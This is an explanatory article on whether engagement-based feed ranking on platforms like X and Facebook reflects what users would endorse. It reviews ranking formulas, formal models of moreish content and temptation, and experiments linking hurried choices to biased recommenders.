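# Do engagement signals track what users would endorse? The evidence from social media feeds

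## What engagement signals are, and what it means to endorse a choice

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts or videos that software orders for that person. A reverse-chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which orders the feed mainly by how likely the user is to act on each item, or how long they are likely to spend on it. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the write-up of a workshop where people from seven platforms met academic researchers.

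An engagement signal is a record of how someone responds to an item, such as a click, like, reply or share, or the time they spend watching it or lingering on it. Much of the appeal of these signals is that platforms can collect enormous numbers of them without asking users anything. They are also ambiguous. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a like on a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys could be for the awards, the artist or the dress. A more serious concern is that people perform many of these actions quickly and with little thought, so a feed built on them might fill up with things people react to but wouldn't pick if they stopped to think.

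### How an engagement-based feed works

X published a description of its ranking code in January 2026, and the sequence in it is typical. The software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows; the rest come from a search across the whole platform for posts that match the user's past engagement. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, muted keywords and blocked authors. For each post that remains, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of a list of actions. Finally the software multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

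score = (weight₁ × P(action₁)) + (weight₂ × P(action₂)) + …

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The January 2026 list has fifteen actions. Eleven are things a user might do with a post that holds their attention: like it, reply, repost it, quote it, click on it, click through to the author's profile, view a video, expand a photo, share the post, dwell on it (pause while scrolling) or follow the author. The other four are complaints: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting. Complaints carry negative weights, so they push a post down.

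X published the formula in January without the weights. Twitter had published an earlier set of weights in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called that the first time a major platform had released its engagement formula. The positive weights below come from three accounts of the 2023 release. The weight for replies comes from the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, and the weight for replies that the post's author answers comes from *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a commentary republished by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The others come from a list in Social Media Today.

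| Predicted action, Twitter 2023 | Weight |
|---|---|
| User replies and the author responds | 75 |
| User replies | 13.5 |
| User opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
| User opens the conversation and replies or likes | 11 |
| User opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 |
| User reposts | 1 |
| User likes | 0.5 |
| User watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |

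The weights in such a table multiply forecasts of what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have already done. A reply has 27 times the weight of a like, but this doesn't mean that one actual reply equals 27 actual likes. The weights differ partly because people like posts far more often than they reply, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the order at all. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a fuller release from August 2026, makes both points about the newer numbers. By that reading, X now predicts about sixty things per post, with a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

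Besides computing the weighted sum, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking systems often have hundreds of further terms. The weights also change. Mick, a user who tracks the public code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 by late September. Nobody seems to have checked his figures independently, but frequent changes would fit what Narayanan wrote about platforms in general.

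An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Post A mocks the user's political party, and the model predicts a 10% chance that the user will reply, very likely in anger. Post B explains how to appeal a parking fine. The user would probably call it worthwhile if asked, but it contains little to reply to.

| | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
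| P(reply) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| P("not interested") | −5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Score | | 0.94 | 0.27 |

Post A ranks first by a wide margin, and nearly all of its score comes from the reply it is likely to provoke. If the weight on replies drops from 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, post A scores 0.04 and post B scores 0.09, so the order flips. (The two posts tie at a reply weight of about 1.6.) The order can also flip with the reply weight still at 10 if the score includes the predicted probability that the user would call the post worthwhile in a survey, a term several platforms have added. If that probability is 0.20 for post A and 0.60 for post B, giving it a weight of 2 raises the scores to 1.34 and 1.47, which puts post B first.

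The user and the posts are the same in all three versions. The formula doesn't account for anger, since a predicted reply adds the same amount whether it would be a thank-you or an insult. Post A may still be the right one to show, because the user may be glad a day later to have answered it.

The weights in a ranking formula sit several levels below a company's goals. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels. The lowest is the terms in the formula. Next are the measures that decide whether a new feature launches, usually after a test of one or two weeks. Above those are team goals, which companies check over six to twelve months against a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get the new features. At the top are company-wide goals such as revenue or daily active users, which is a measure of retention, or whether people keep coming back. So "platforms maximize engagement"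 can be true of a formula but a poor description of what the company is trying to achieve.

### Revealed, stated and ideal preferences

Economists use the term revealed preference for a preference inferred from what a person does. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe engagement-based ranking as an application of this idea, because the system treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. They contrast this with stated preference, which a person reports when asked. They asked Twitter users, about individual tweets, whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter.

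An ideal preference is what a person says they would ideally choose, as opposed to what they say they actually choose. For example, someone might report that they actually choose celebrity gossip but would ideally choose science news. Because both are self-reported, the gap is between two of the person's own statements, not between what they say and what they do.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023), a commentary, gives several reasons why behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. People often act out of habit. Most smokers want to quit, but an algorithm trained on their behaviour would infer that they firmly like cigarettes. Behaviour also depends on context. People save more for retirement when the deductions come out of future raises than when they come out of present income, so whether an algorithm infers that they are thrifty depends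 on the setting it was trained in. People also have conflicts between what is rewarding now ("wants") and what they think is better for them over time ("shoulds"). The commentary reports that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows the algorithm recommends.

Much of this rests on a distinction between automatic behaviour, which is fast and takes little deliberation, and deliberate behaviour, which is slow and takes effort. Psychologists often call the two System 1 and System 2. Lerman (2026) applies the distinction to feeds in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. The paper argues that fast reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so a system that optimizes for prediction will end up favouring them. This is a position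 paper and doesn't test the argument, but it describes the mechanism that many critics of engagement ranking have in mind.

The two-system picture is a simplification. Speed, effort and awareness don't always go together, and a single action can mix them. For example, a person may open a reply box on impulse and then spend ten minutes on the wording. Engagement signals also differ in these respects. Narayanan argued in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that ranking on passive signals such as dwell time amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at, and he was pleased to find no passive signals in Twitter's 2023 formula. Milli and colleagues, however, counted that formula's two-minute stay in a conversation as lingering. There is no such doubt about X's January 2026 list, which includes dwell by name.

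An endorsed choice is one the person stands by on reflection, and many automatic choices meet that standard. Someone who taps on every photo of a niece without thinking would, if asked, be happy to go on doing it. A person can also deliberate at length over a reply to a stranger and regret it the next morning. Whether a choice was automatic is therefore at best a clue to whether the person would endorse it.

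### How researchers try to measure endorsement

Nobody can observe endorsement directly, so every study uses a stand-in. Five turn up repeatedly, and each can go wrong in its own way.

- Survey answers about a specific post, such as whether the user wants more like it or found it worth their time. People often know that they prefer one thing to another without knowing why, as Morewedge and colleagues point out, and someone who rates twenty posts in a row may answer about as thoughtfully as they would tap "like".
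- Ideal preferences. Stating an ideal costs nothing. A user may sincerely value learning about the economy and still find that sports news is all they can manage after work, and a feed built to the ideal could leave that person with nothing they want to read at nine in the evening.
- Personal values, which researchers measure with a questionnaire and then compare with the values that posts express. A person can care a great deal about, say, tradition or helping others and have no wish to read posts about it.
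- Choices made in advance, like the watch list. These escape the pull of the moment, but the person makes them without knowing what mood, company or free time the moment will bring. The earlier choice isn't automatically the wiser one.
- Payment to limit one's own use. Giving up money is a stronger sign than ticking a box. But it concerns the total amount of use, and someone might pay to cut their hours on a feed while approving of nearly every post in it.

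All of these measures can represent a platform's users better than engagement data do, if researchers collect them from a proper sample. A small fraction of users often produces most of the likes and replies on a platform, so engagement data over-represent those people. Platforms can avoid this by showing a survey to randomly chosen users.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of engagement ranking often run three claims together:

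1. Engagement differs from what users say they want.
2. Automatic behaviour causes the difference.
3. The difference lowers users' welfare.

Any of them could hold while the next one fails.

To show that engagement and stated wishes differ, a study has to measure both for the same people and the same posts. If it compares total likes with average survey answers, the gap may exist only because the people who like the most posts aren't the ones who answered the survey. Some disagreement is also inevitable because both measures are noisy; people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. A systematic gap is more informative, such as when angry political posts consistently do better on engagement than on the survey. But it doesn't show which measure is closer to what people would endorse.

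It is much harder to establish that automatic behaviour is the cause. Suppose that emotional posts draw more engagement. Milli and colleagues point out that users may have chosen to follow emotional accounts, in which case the engagement reflects a deliberate decision. Comparing the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological feed from the same accounts controls for that choice, but users might still deliberately prefer the more emotional posts from those accounts and have no button for saying so. Similarly, studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, after many people had suspected that the site's recommendations led them there.

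Asking users about each post narrows the gap further, since it shows whether they want the posts the algorithm picked. It doesn't show what they were thinking when they engaged. An angry reply may be a considered attempt to correct a falsehood, a like may be politeness to a colleague, and a click may be reasonable curiosity about a headline that turned out to be empty. In each case, engagement would differ from stated wishes even though the user hadn't failed to deliberate. The most direct test would be to vary how much the same people deliberate over the same posts, then check whether the signals and a ranker trained on them change. A weaker test compares algorithms trained on quick behaviour with those trained on considered behaviour. Morewedge and colleagues cite one such audit at Facebook, which found more bias with quick behaviour.

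Neither kind of result is enough to support a claim about welfare, meaning how well off the user is. People may scroll past things they would never recommend to a friend and be no worse off. Supporting such a claim requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds and then measures an outcome outside the feed, such as reported well-being, whether they judge their time well spent, or what they would pay to keep the version they had. Experiments in which people quit a platform altogether are easier for outside researchers to run, but quitting changes both what people see and how they spend the freed hours, so a better mood afterwards doesn't show that the ranking was the cause.

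## Models of how engagement and user welfare come apart

With a formal model, a researcher can avoid having to measure welfare by assuming what the user values and how the user behaves, then working out what a platform would record. Such a model can show that engagement could rise while the user becomes worse off, and under what conditions, but not whether this happens on any actual platform or how large the effect is.

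Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can only see what they do. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. The model leaves out profit, so any harm to the user comes from the platform misreading behaviour.

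### A session that runs too long

The user goes through a stream of items one at a time. Part of the user is deliberate and looks ahead, and part is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. Four quantities describe the situation:

- Value (v̄) is what an average item is worth to the deliberate side while the user still wants more.
- The outside option (W) is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
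- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the user still wants more. Otherwise the user has had enough, and further items in that session are worth nothing.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item triggers an impulse to go on to the next one. When it does, the user continues without considering whether to leave.

A session therefore has two parts. At first the user still wants more, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Then the user has had enough but stays until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, and each costs the user W in lost time. Adding the parts gives

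average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate side can estimate this utility in advance. If it is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

In these formulas, whether a longer session benefits the user depends on why it is longer. If the user stays interested for longer, each extra item adds v̄ − W to their utility. If the content is more moreish, each extra item subtracts W. The examples below show one case of each, using an invented item value of 4 and outside option of 1.

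| | Starting point | Longer span | More moreish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span (q) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items the user wants | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Unwanted items | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average session length | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Average utility | 5 | 14 | 2 |

Both changes double the length of the session. One nearly triples the user's utility, and the other cuts it by more than half.

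If the content becomes even more moreish, sessions keep lengthening until p reaches about 0.86, where the average session is eight items long and worth nothing to the user. Past that point the user stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe as going "cold turkey". A platform that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily and then suddenly collapse. It would also settle on the worst feed the user was still willing to open, because sessions are longest there.

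Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 4 + 2p, while span stays at 0.5. Utility rises from 6 at p = 0 to a peak of 7 at p = 0.5, where sessions average three items. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at p of about 0.91, where sessions average almost twelve items. A platform that started at p = 0 and raised p to increase engagement would help its users at first and then harm them, while average session length rose throughout.

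Engagement and utility can diverge even when the user has no impulsive side. Suppose someone with p = 0 wants to learn how to fix a tap. If the videos are worth 4 each and have a span of 0.5, the user watches two and gets a utility of 6. If a drawn-out series is worth 2 per video and has a span of 0.8, the user watches five and gets a utility of 5. The series gets more engagement only because it takes longer to deliver what the user came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value. A gap between engagement and welfare therefore does not by itself show that automatic behaviour caused it.

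They also prove that maximizing engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.1, every item is worth between 3.9 and 4.1, and the best possible feed gives five-item sessions with a utility of about 15. Choosing the most engaging feed instead would lower the user's utility by at most about 1.5. Whether engagement is a reasonable guide thus depends on what content is available, and could differ between science videos and celebrity gossip on the same platform.

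Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate side's preferences as the user's actual preferences, so their model doesn't easily account for someone who is glad to have acted on an impulse. Users in the model also never change, whereas Lerman argues that a feed shapes the behaviour used to train its next version. The model measures engagement only by the number of items consumed, leaving out likes and replies, which account for much of the weight in a formula like Twitter's.

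### Why engagement data can't identify utility

The two users in the table who average six items per session have the same full distribution of session lengths, including the same shares of one-item and ten-item sessions. Session length in the model is the sum of two independent waiting times, minus one item, and swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of that sum. Collecting more sessions would therefore measure the distribution more precisely, but it wouldn't help the platform tell whether a user has a longer span or a more moreish feed.

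The philosophy paper *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes a similar point in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A recommender that uses only behavioural data can't distinguish use that a person endorses from use that they don't. The paper also claims that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires, but that doesn't follow. Engagement may still correlate well with endorsement across many cases, even if it can't distinguish the two kinds of use in any one case, so the strength of the correlation has to be measured.

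Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra data that could separate the two users, the most direct being a survey after each session. In the worked example, a ten-item session gives an average utility of about 24 to the user with the longer span and about 0.3 to the user with the more moreish feed. The first user's utility keeps rising with session length. The second user does best in sessions of three or four items, and sessions longer than ten leave them worse off than not visiting at all. So if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to put down. Surveys are far scarcer than behavioural records, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out where engagement can be trusted.

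A platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare this with how much they do spend. Both users consume six items, but the one with the longer span wants five and the one with the more moreish feed wants only two. The gap between the two amounts, or regretted time, helps detect moreishness but would make a poor target, because a platform could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

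Other clues come from behaviour outside a single session. If a change lengthens sessions while fewer people visit, moreishness is a likely explanation, because people with better things to do are the first to stop visiting. Suggested breaks also help, because they give people who stayed on impulse a chance to leave, while those who still want more will carry on. Autoplay should have the opposite effect, so if turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. If more users add break reminders to their feeds as a platform optimizes for engagement, the platform is probably gaining engagement in ways that leave them worse off.

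These clues are still engagement data in a broad sense, so behaviour can sometimes reveal something about utility. But interpreting each one requires an assumption from outside the data. Kleinberg and colleagues say that inferring utility from design changes depends on the designer already having some idea of what autoplay or a break does to the user.

### Choosing between tempting and worthwhile items

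Staying too long is only one way to act against one's own wishes. A person can also pick the wrong thing to watch. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two properties: enrichment, which is the value the user gets from consuming it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both can differ from one user to another. The user picks whichever option has the highest

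choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much enrichment counts. There is always an option off the platform as well, and what it is changes from one occasion to the next.

The following invented example uses λ = 0.25, for a user who is easily tempted.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 |
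| Popular science video | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Off the platform: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Off the platform: studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

Suppose the alternative is gambling, which gives the user no enrichment. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user will gamble instead. The user would watch either of the other videos, and the popular science video is the better recommendation because it gives an enrichment of 6, while the cat video gives 1. If the alternative is studying, the user will still watch the popular science video, but will get 6 instead of the 9 that studying gives. The best recommendation is then the documentary, because the user will ignore it and study. Showing all three videos is a mistake in both cases, since the user will always choose the cat video.

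Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform doesn't need to plan ahead. Its best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account the chance that the user goes elsewhere and what they would get there. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything about the user and the options except which outside option is available at that moment.

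Real platforms know much less, and choices alone don't separate enrichment from temptation. Anwar and colleagues therefore add ratings. They assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. If the weight on enrichment is 0.75 in ratings, the cat video has a rating score of 3.25 against a choice score of 7.75. With both weights known, the platform has two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives

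enrichment = (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2

which comes to 1 for the cat video, as it should. If people weighed enrichment equally in both settings, ratings would only repeat what the choices had already shown.

The answer is sensitive to the weights. If ratings reflected enrichment alone, the same rating would put the cat video's enrichment at 3.25. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights jointly with the rest of the model by assuming that a few numbers can summarize each user and item. They also need to know how enriching people's alternatives are, and suggest using brief surveys to find out. The assumption about ratings fails if people rate items as hastily as they choose them.

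The evidence that the method works comes from simulations. In the main one, 1,000 artificial users received 15 recommendations per round from a pool of 250 items, and the method produced more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. When the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks or temptation did better than ranking by ratings or enrichment, because it kept users away from those worse alternatives. A second simulation used real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset but simulated choices, and it assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. Users in both simulations behaved as the model assumes people do, so neither simulation tests whether real people behave that way.

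Anwar and colleagues say that their results apply more to YouTube and Netflix than to X, Instagram or Facebook. On a scrolling feed, a person has usually consumed a short post before they can decide whether to.

### Inferring value from return visits

Surveys and ratings are expensive, so it would help to find a behaviour that reflects considered judgment. One candidate is returning to the platform. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same problem as the other models, which is that likes, shares and watch time mix impulsive reactions with decisions that serve the user's goals. Its method, developed at Meta, estimates utility from when users return and ignores what they do while there.

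The method uses a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen. Each interaction raises the user's rate of return, and this effect fades over time. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the effect fades faster for instant gratification than for real utility. Given enough visits, the model can then separate the two by how long their effects last.

Suppose a clickbait session adds 0.5 visits a day to someone's usual rate, and the effect halves every day. A useful session adds only 0.1 visits a day, but the effect takes 30 days to halve. At first, the clickbait's effect is five times as large. A week later it has shrunk to about 0.004 visits a day, while the useful session still adds about 0.085. Over the long run, the clickbait produces fewer than one extra visit and the useful session produces about four. A platform that measured only the next day's visits would choose the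 clickbait.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) similarly links utility to return visits. In its model, utility comes from ratings, and a person's rate of use rises when the utility of what they consume exceeds a threshold and falls when it doesn't. Extended use also reduces interest, so a platform that cares about long-term engagement may have a reason to suggest a break.

This approach depends on the assumption that people return in the long run because they endorse what they got. Kleinberg and colleagues' model offers some support, because the user's deliberate side decides whether to visit. But a visit in the model shows only that the user expects to be no worse off for it, and the user with the longest sessions gains nothing from visiting. The model also assumes that people predict their own behaviour accurately. Someone who opens an app every evening expecting to stay two minutes,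 and always stays longer, could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off.

Habit is a more serious objection. A person may open an app at every bus stop because they have done so for years, without consciously deciding to. Because habits last, a method that separates impulse from utility by how quickly the effects fade would count them as utility. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave habit out of their model, and they acknowledge that it may play a major part in overconsumption. People also return because their friends or customers are there. Conversely, a post that explains how to appeal a parking fine may be very useful but give the reader no reason to come back the next day. Return visits probably filter out some of the crudest kinds of clickbait, but treating them as endorsement requires independent evidence.

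### Predictions that researchers can test

All of these models assume the conflict they analyse. If p is zero, or temptation carries no weight in people's choices, there are no impulsive choices to explain. The models can't show how often real people face this conflict, but they imply different observations depending on the answer.

If much of people's use is impulsive, turning off autoplay or adding a pause should shorten sessions considerably, and people should be at least as satisfied with the shorter sessions. The reduction should be larger for content that people say they regret. If people stay because they are interested, most will continue after the pause, and those who end up spending less time on the platform will miss that time.

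If temptation explains the gap between people's choices and their ratings, choices should move towards ratings when people have to stop and think or choose in advance. If considered choices match quick ones, something else must explain the gap. The economist Amanda Agan and co-authors have a formal model of how bias in clicks carries over into an algorithm's ranking.

Months-long experiments could show whether changes that raise engagement make users worse off. A change that makes a feed more moreish should lengthen sessions but eventually reduce the number of people who visit, while a change that extends people's interest should increase both. A test of a week or two could easily miss the difference, because people need time to notice that they no longer enjoy an app.

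To distinguish habit from endorsement, a platform could give a random group of users a feed that they rate as clearly worse. If people return for the feed's content, they should visit less as they learn what the new feed is like. Users who return out of habit should keep opening the app about as often as before, at least until something interrupts the routine.

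## Tests of whether rankers learn automatic behaviour

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether rankers learn automatic behaviour by making some people choose films in a hurry, giving others plenty of time, and training a separate ranker on each group's choices. They then looked for the same pattern on Facebook in the United States and India. Their study is the most direct test of the claim that automatic behaviour causes the gap between engagement and what people want. It was still a working paper as of March 2026, when its entry in RePEc, a catalogue of economics research, listed no journal version.

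The study is about prejudice, which suits the question because many people who show it in snap decisions sincerely reject it. People tend to favour members of their own group over an out-group, and a large body of psychology suggests that they do so more when they act quickly. Agan and colleagues use slower choices in the laboratory and users' own ratings on Facebook as proxies for endorsement.

### From biased clicks to a biased ranking

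Agan and colleagues start with a model of clicking:

Pr(click) = logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

Here u is the value of the post to the user, and g is 1 if the post comes from the out-group and 0 if it comes from the user's own group. The size of the bias is b, which is larger when people choose quickly. The logistic function turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50%.

Suppose u = 1. The user clicks on an own-group post with probability 0.73. For an equally valuable out-group post, the probability is 0.71 if the user takes some care (b = 0.1) and 0.67 if the user is in a hurry (b = 0.3). A ranker that sorts posts by clicks will therefore rank the out-group post too low, and the error will be larger if the clicks came from people in a hurry.

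Oddly, the formula penalizes out-group posts only when u is positive. Multiplying by (1 − b) pulls u towards zero, so it lowers the click rate of posts that people click on more than half the time and raises the click rate of all the others. If u = −1 and b = 0.3, the user clicks on an own-group post with probability 0.27 and an out-group post with probability 0.33. Most posts on a real feed have a negative u. In the first laboratory experiment, people chose about 19% of the films they saw, which corresponds to a u of about −1.5. At that value, the formula implies that haste helps the out-group. Subtracting the bias instead, as in logistic(u − b × g), would lower the click rate at every value of u. The experiments don't depend on the exact formula, so this flaw in it doesn't undermine the general idea.

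A ranker can also amplify a small bias. It makes predictions about a post by averaging over posts with similar features, which Agan and colleagues compare to stereotyping. If users hurry past some out-group posts, the ranker may rank all out-group posts lower, even for users who have no bias.

In one of their simulations, own-group posts have an average click rate of 51% and out-group posts 50%, but individual posts vary a lot, mostly for reasons the ranker can't observe. If one post is drawn at random from each group, the own-group post has the higher actual click rate about 56% of the time, but the higher predicted click rate about 76% of the time. The gap arises because the prediction misses most of the variation that can put the out-group post ahead. A ranker with more detailed data would magnify the bias less.

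### Choosing films in a hurry

In the laboratory experiments, Agan and colleagues recruited people on Prolific, an online research platform, and asked them to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender, such as Meredith H. or Jamal F., that signalled a race and a gender. They assigned the names at random, so the films recommended by own-group and out-group names were equally good on average. Participants saw the films three at a time. Afterwards they got a link to watch one of their chosen films, and 72% opened it.

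The rushed participants had five minutes, were warned that this wasn't much time, and saw a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The unrushed participants had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a slower clock. In experiment 1, the rushed group took 3.8 minutes on average and the unrushed group took 5.7.

Experiment 1 had 981 participants, whose racial mix roughly matched that of the US population. Experiment 2 had 753 participants, all of them white men, which was meant to make the groups easier to define. A recommender counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender. For a white man, that left only Black and Hispanic women in the out-group, and they recommended about 15% of the films he saw.

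Agan and colleagues then trained two rankers for each experiment, one on 70% of the rushed participants and one on 70% of the unrushed. Each was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included the film's rating, whether it was in the participant's favourite genre, the participant's age, education, race and gender, and the recommender's race and gender. Both rankers ordered films for the same people, whose choices were in neither ranker's training data.

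The table gives the advantage of own-group films over out-group films. For choices, this is the difference in the percentage of films seen that participants picked. For rankers, it is the difference in average position. The standard error measures uncertainty, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Own-group advantage | Unrushed | Rushed | Difference | Standard error of difference |
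|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, choices (points) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Experiment 1, ranker (slots) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 2, choices (points) | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Experiment 2, ranker (slots) | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

These figures come from the paper's regressions. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the choices in experiment 1, with an advantage of 1.4 points when people weren't rushed and 3.1 points when they were. The text also describes the 0.5-point gap in experiment 2 as 12% of the out-group rate, but the regression implies about 4%.

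The results of experiment 1 fit the theory. Rushed participants favoured their own group by 2.1 percentage points more than unrushed participants did, a barely statistically significant difference. They chose own-group films about as often as unrushed participants (19.4% against 19.1% of those they saw) but chose fewer out-group films (16.4% against 18.2%). The ranker trained on rushed choices also favoured own-group films more than the ranker trained on unrushed choices did.

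In experiment 2, rushing had no detectable effect on people's choices. The estimate is slightly negative, but too imprecise to rule out a true effect of up to about 2 points. A rough average of the two experiments, weighted by precision, puts the effect of rushing at 1.1 points (standard error 0.8). This is in the predicted direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

The results for the rankers look stronger, because the one trained on rushed choices was more biased in both experiments. Agan and colleagues explain the result in experiment 2 by saying that a ranker averages out much of the noise in individual choices, which makes a bias easier to detect. They also point out that a small gap in click rates can become a large gap in rank.

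However, averaging doesn't remove noise in the training data. Suppose one group of participants happened to like the films with own-group names. A ranker trained on their choices would learn this pattern and apply it consistently to everyone else, so its bias would look very precise even though it arose by chance. The simulation described above has the same problem. If we keep its other numbers but set the true bias to zero, comparing the groups' predicted click rates would still give a "significant" difference about 70% of the time, compared with 5% for a valid test.

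The standard errors therefore show that these particular rankers differed, but not that rushed choices would generally produce a more biased ranker. Experiment 2 gives reason to doubt that they would, since people in the rushed group showed slightly less own-group favouritism than those in the unrushed group, and reducing noise alone wouldn't reverse that difference. In *Human Connections and Algorithmic Biases*, the slides for a 2022 talk, Agan, Davenport and colleagues also reported that out-group films ranked lower only when the training data came from the rushed condition, whereas in the 2023 paper both rankers in both experiments ranked them lower. Training hundreds of rankers on different random samples of the participants would show how much the results vary.

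### Whether rushing made the choices automatic

If rushing does increase own-group favouritism, the reason could be that participants use a recommender's name as a weak clue to whether they would enjoy the film, since tastes in films differ somewhat by race and gender. Agan and colleagues reply that in that case names should also matter when people have more time, and they find that names don't.

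This reply isn't convincing, because a clue is most useful to someone who has no better information. Participants with 15 minutes can read the reviews and ignore the names, while those with five minutes may sensibly rely on the names. One person in the rushed group complained that the timer was "too fast to be able to read any of the recommendations". A better test would give both groups the same information and put only one under time pressure, or give people a distracting task instead of a shorter deadline.

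The experiment also didn't establish which choices people would endorse. Agan and colleagues treat the unrushed choices as closer to people's preferences, which is plausible, since few people would say they want to pick films by the reviewer's race. They asked participants at the end how satisfied they were with their chosen films, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups' answers. If the rushed participants were just as satisfied, it would be harder to argue that rushing had led them away from what they wanted.

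Experiment 3 tested how a biased list affects people's choices. Another 757 white men chose films under time pressure. Half saw the films in random order, and half saw them ordered by the ranker trained on rushed choices from experiment 2. This ranker put own-group films an average of 8.3 slots above out-group films, about the same boost it gave films in the participant's favourite genre. Participants who saw the ranked order favoured their own group by 4.3 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.8 points for those who saw the random order.

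Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because people are less likely to choose out-group films when they see them, and the ranker makes people less likely to see those films early. If a platform used the new choices to train its next ranker, the bias could grow. But only the people with the ranked list were told that the films the researchers thought they would like most came first, so some of the increase could come from trust in the recommendation instead of haste.

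### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues looked for the same effect on a real platform by comparing two Facebook products. News Feed orders posts, which people scroll through and react to quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and adding a friend is a less frequent decision with higher stakes. If automatic behaviour is the source of bias, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

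They first surveyed 300 people to check whether people deliberate more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. Respondents reported more deliberation about adding a friend on all nine measures, which included mental effort, careful consideration and time taken. The differences ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations (SD), a unit that makes different scales comparable. The difference on a simple average of the measures was 0.22 SD, which is fairly small. People may also not be good at reporting how automatic their own behaviour is.

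For the US audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens with a research assistant on a video call in 2020. They rated each of the first 60 unsponsored posts in their feeds from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Without telling them, the assistant noted the apparent race of each person who had posted. Then 436 of the users rated how familiar they were with each person in 60 friend suggestions.

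News Feed put own-group posts 1.19 slots higher than out-group posts with the same rating. A post rated one SD higher appeared 1.69 slots higher, so being from the user's own group raised a post about as much as 0.7 SD of stated preference. Both shifts are small in a list of 60. The ratings showed almost no favouritism, with 25.1% of own-group posts and 24.9% of out-group posts rated in the top quarter.

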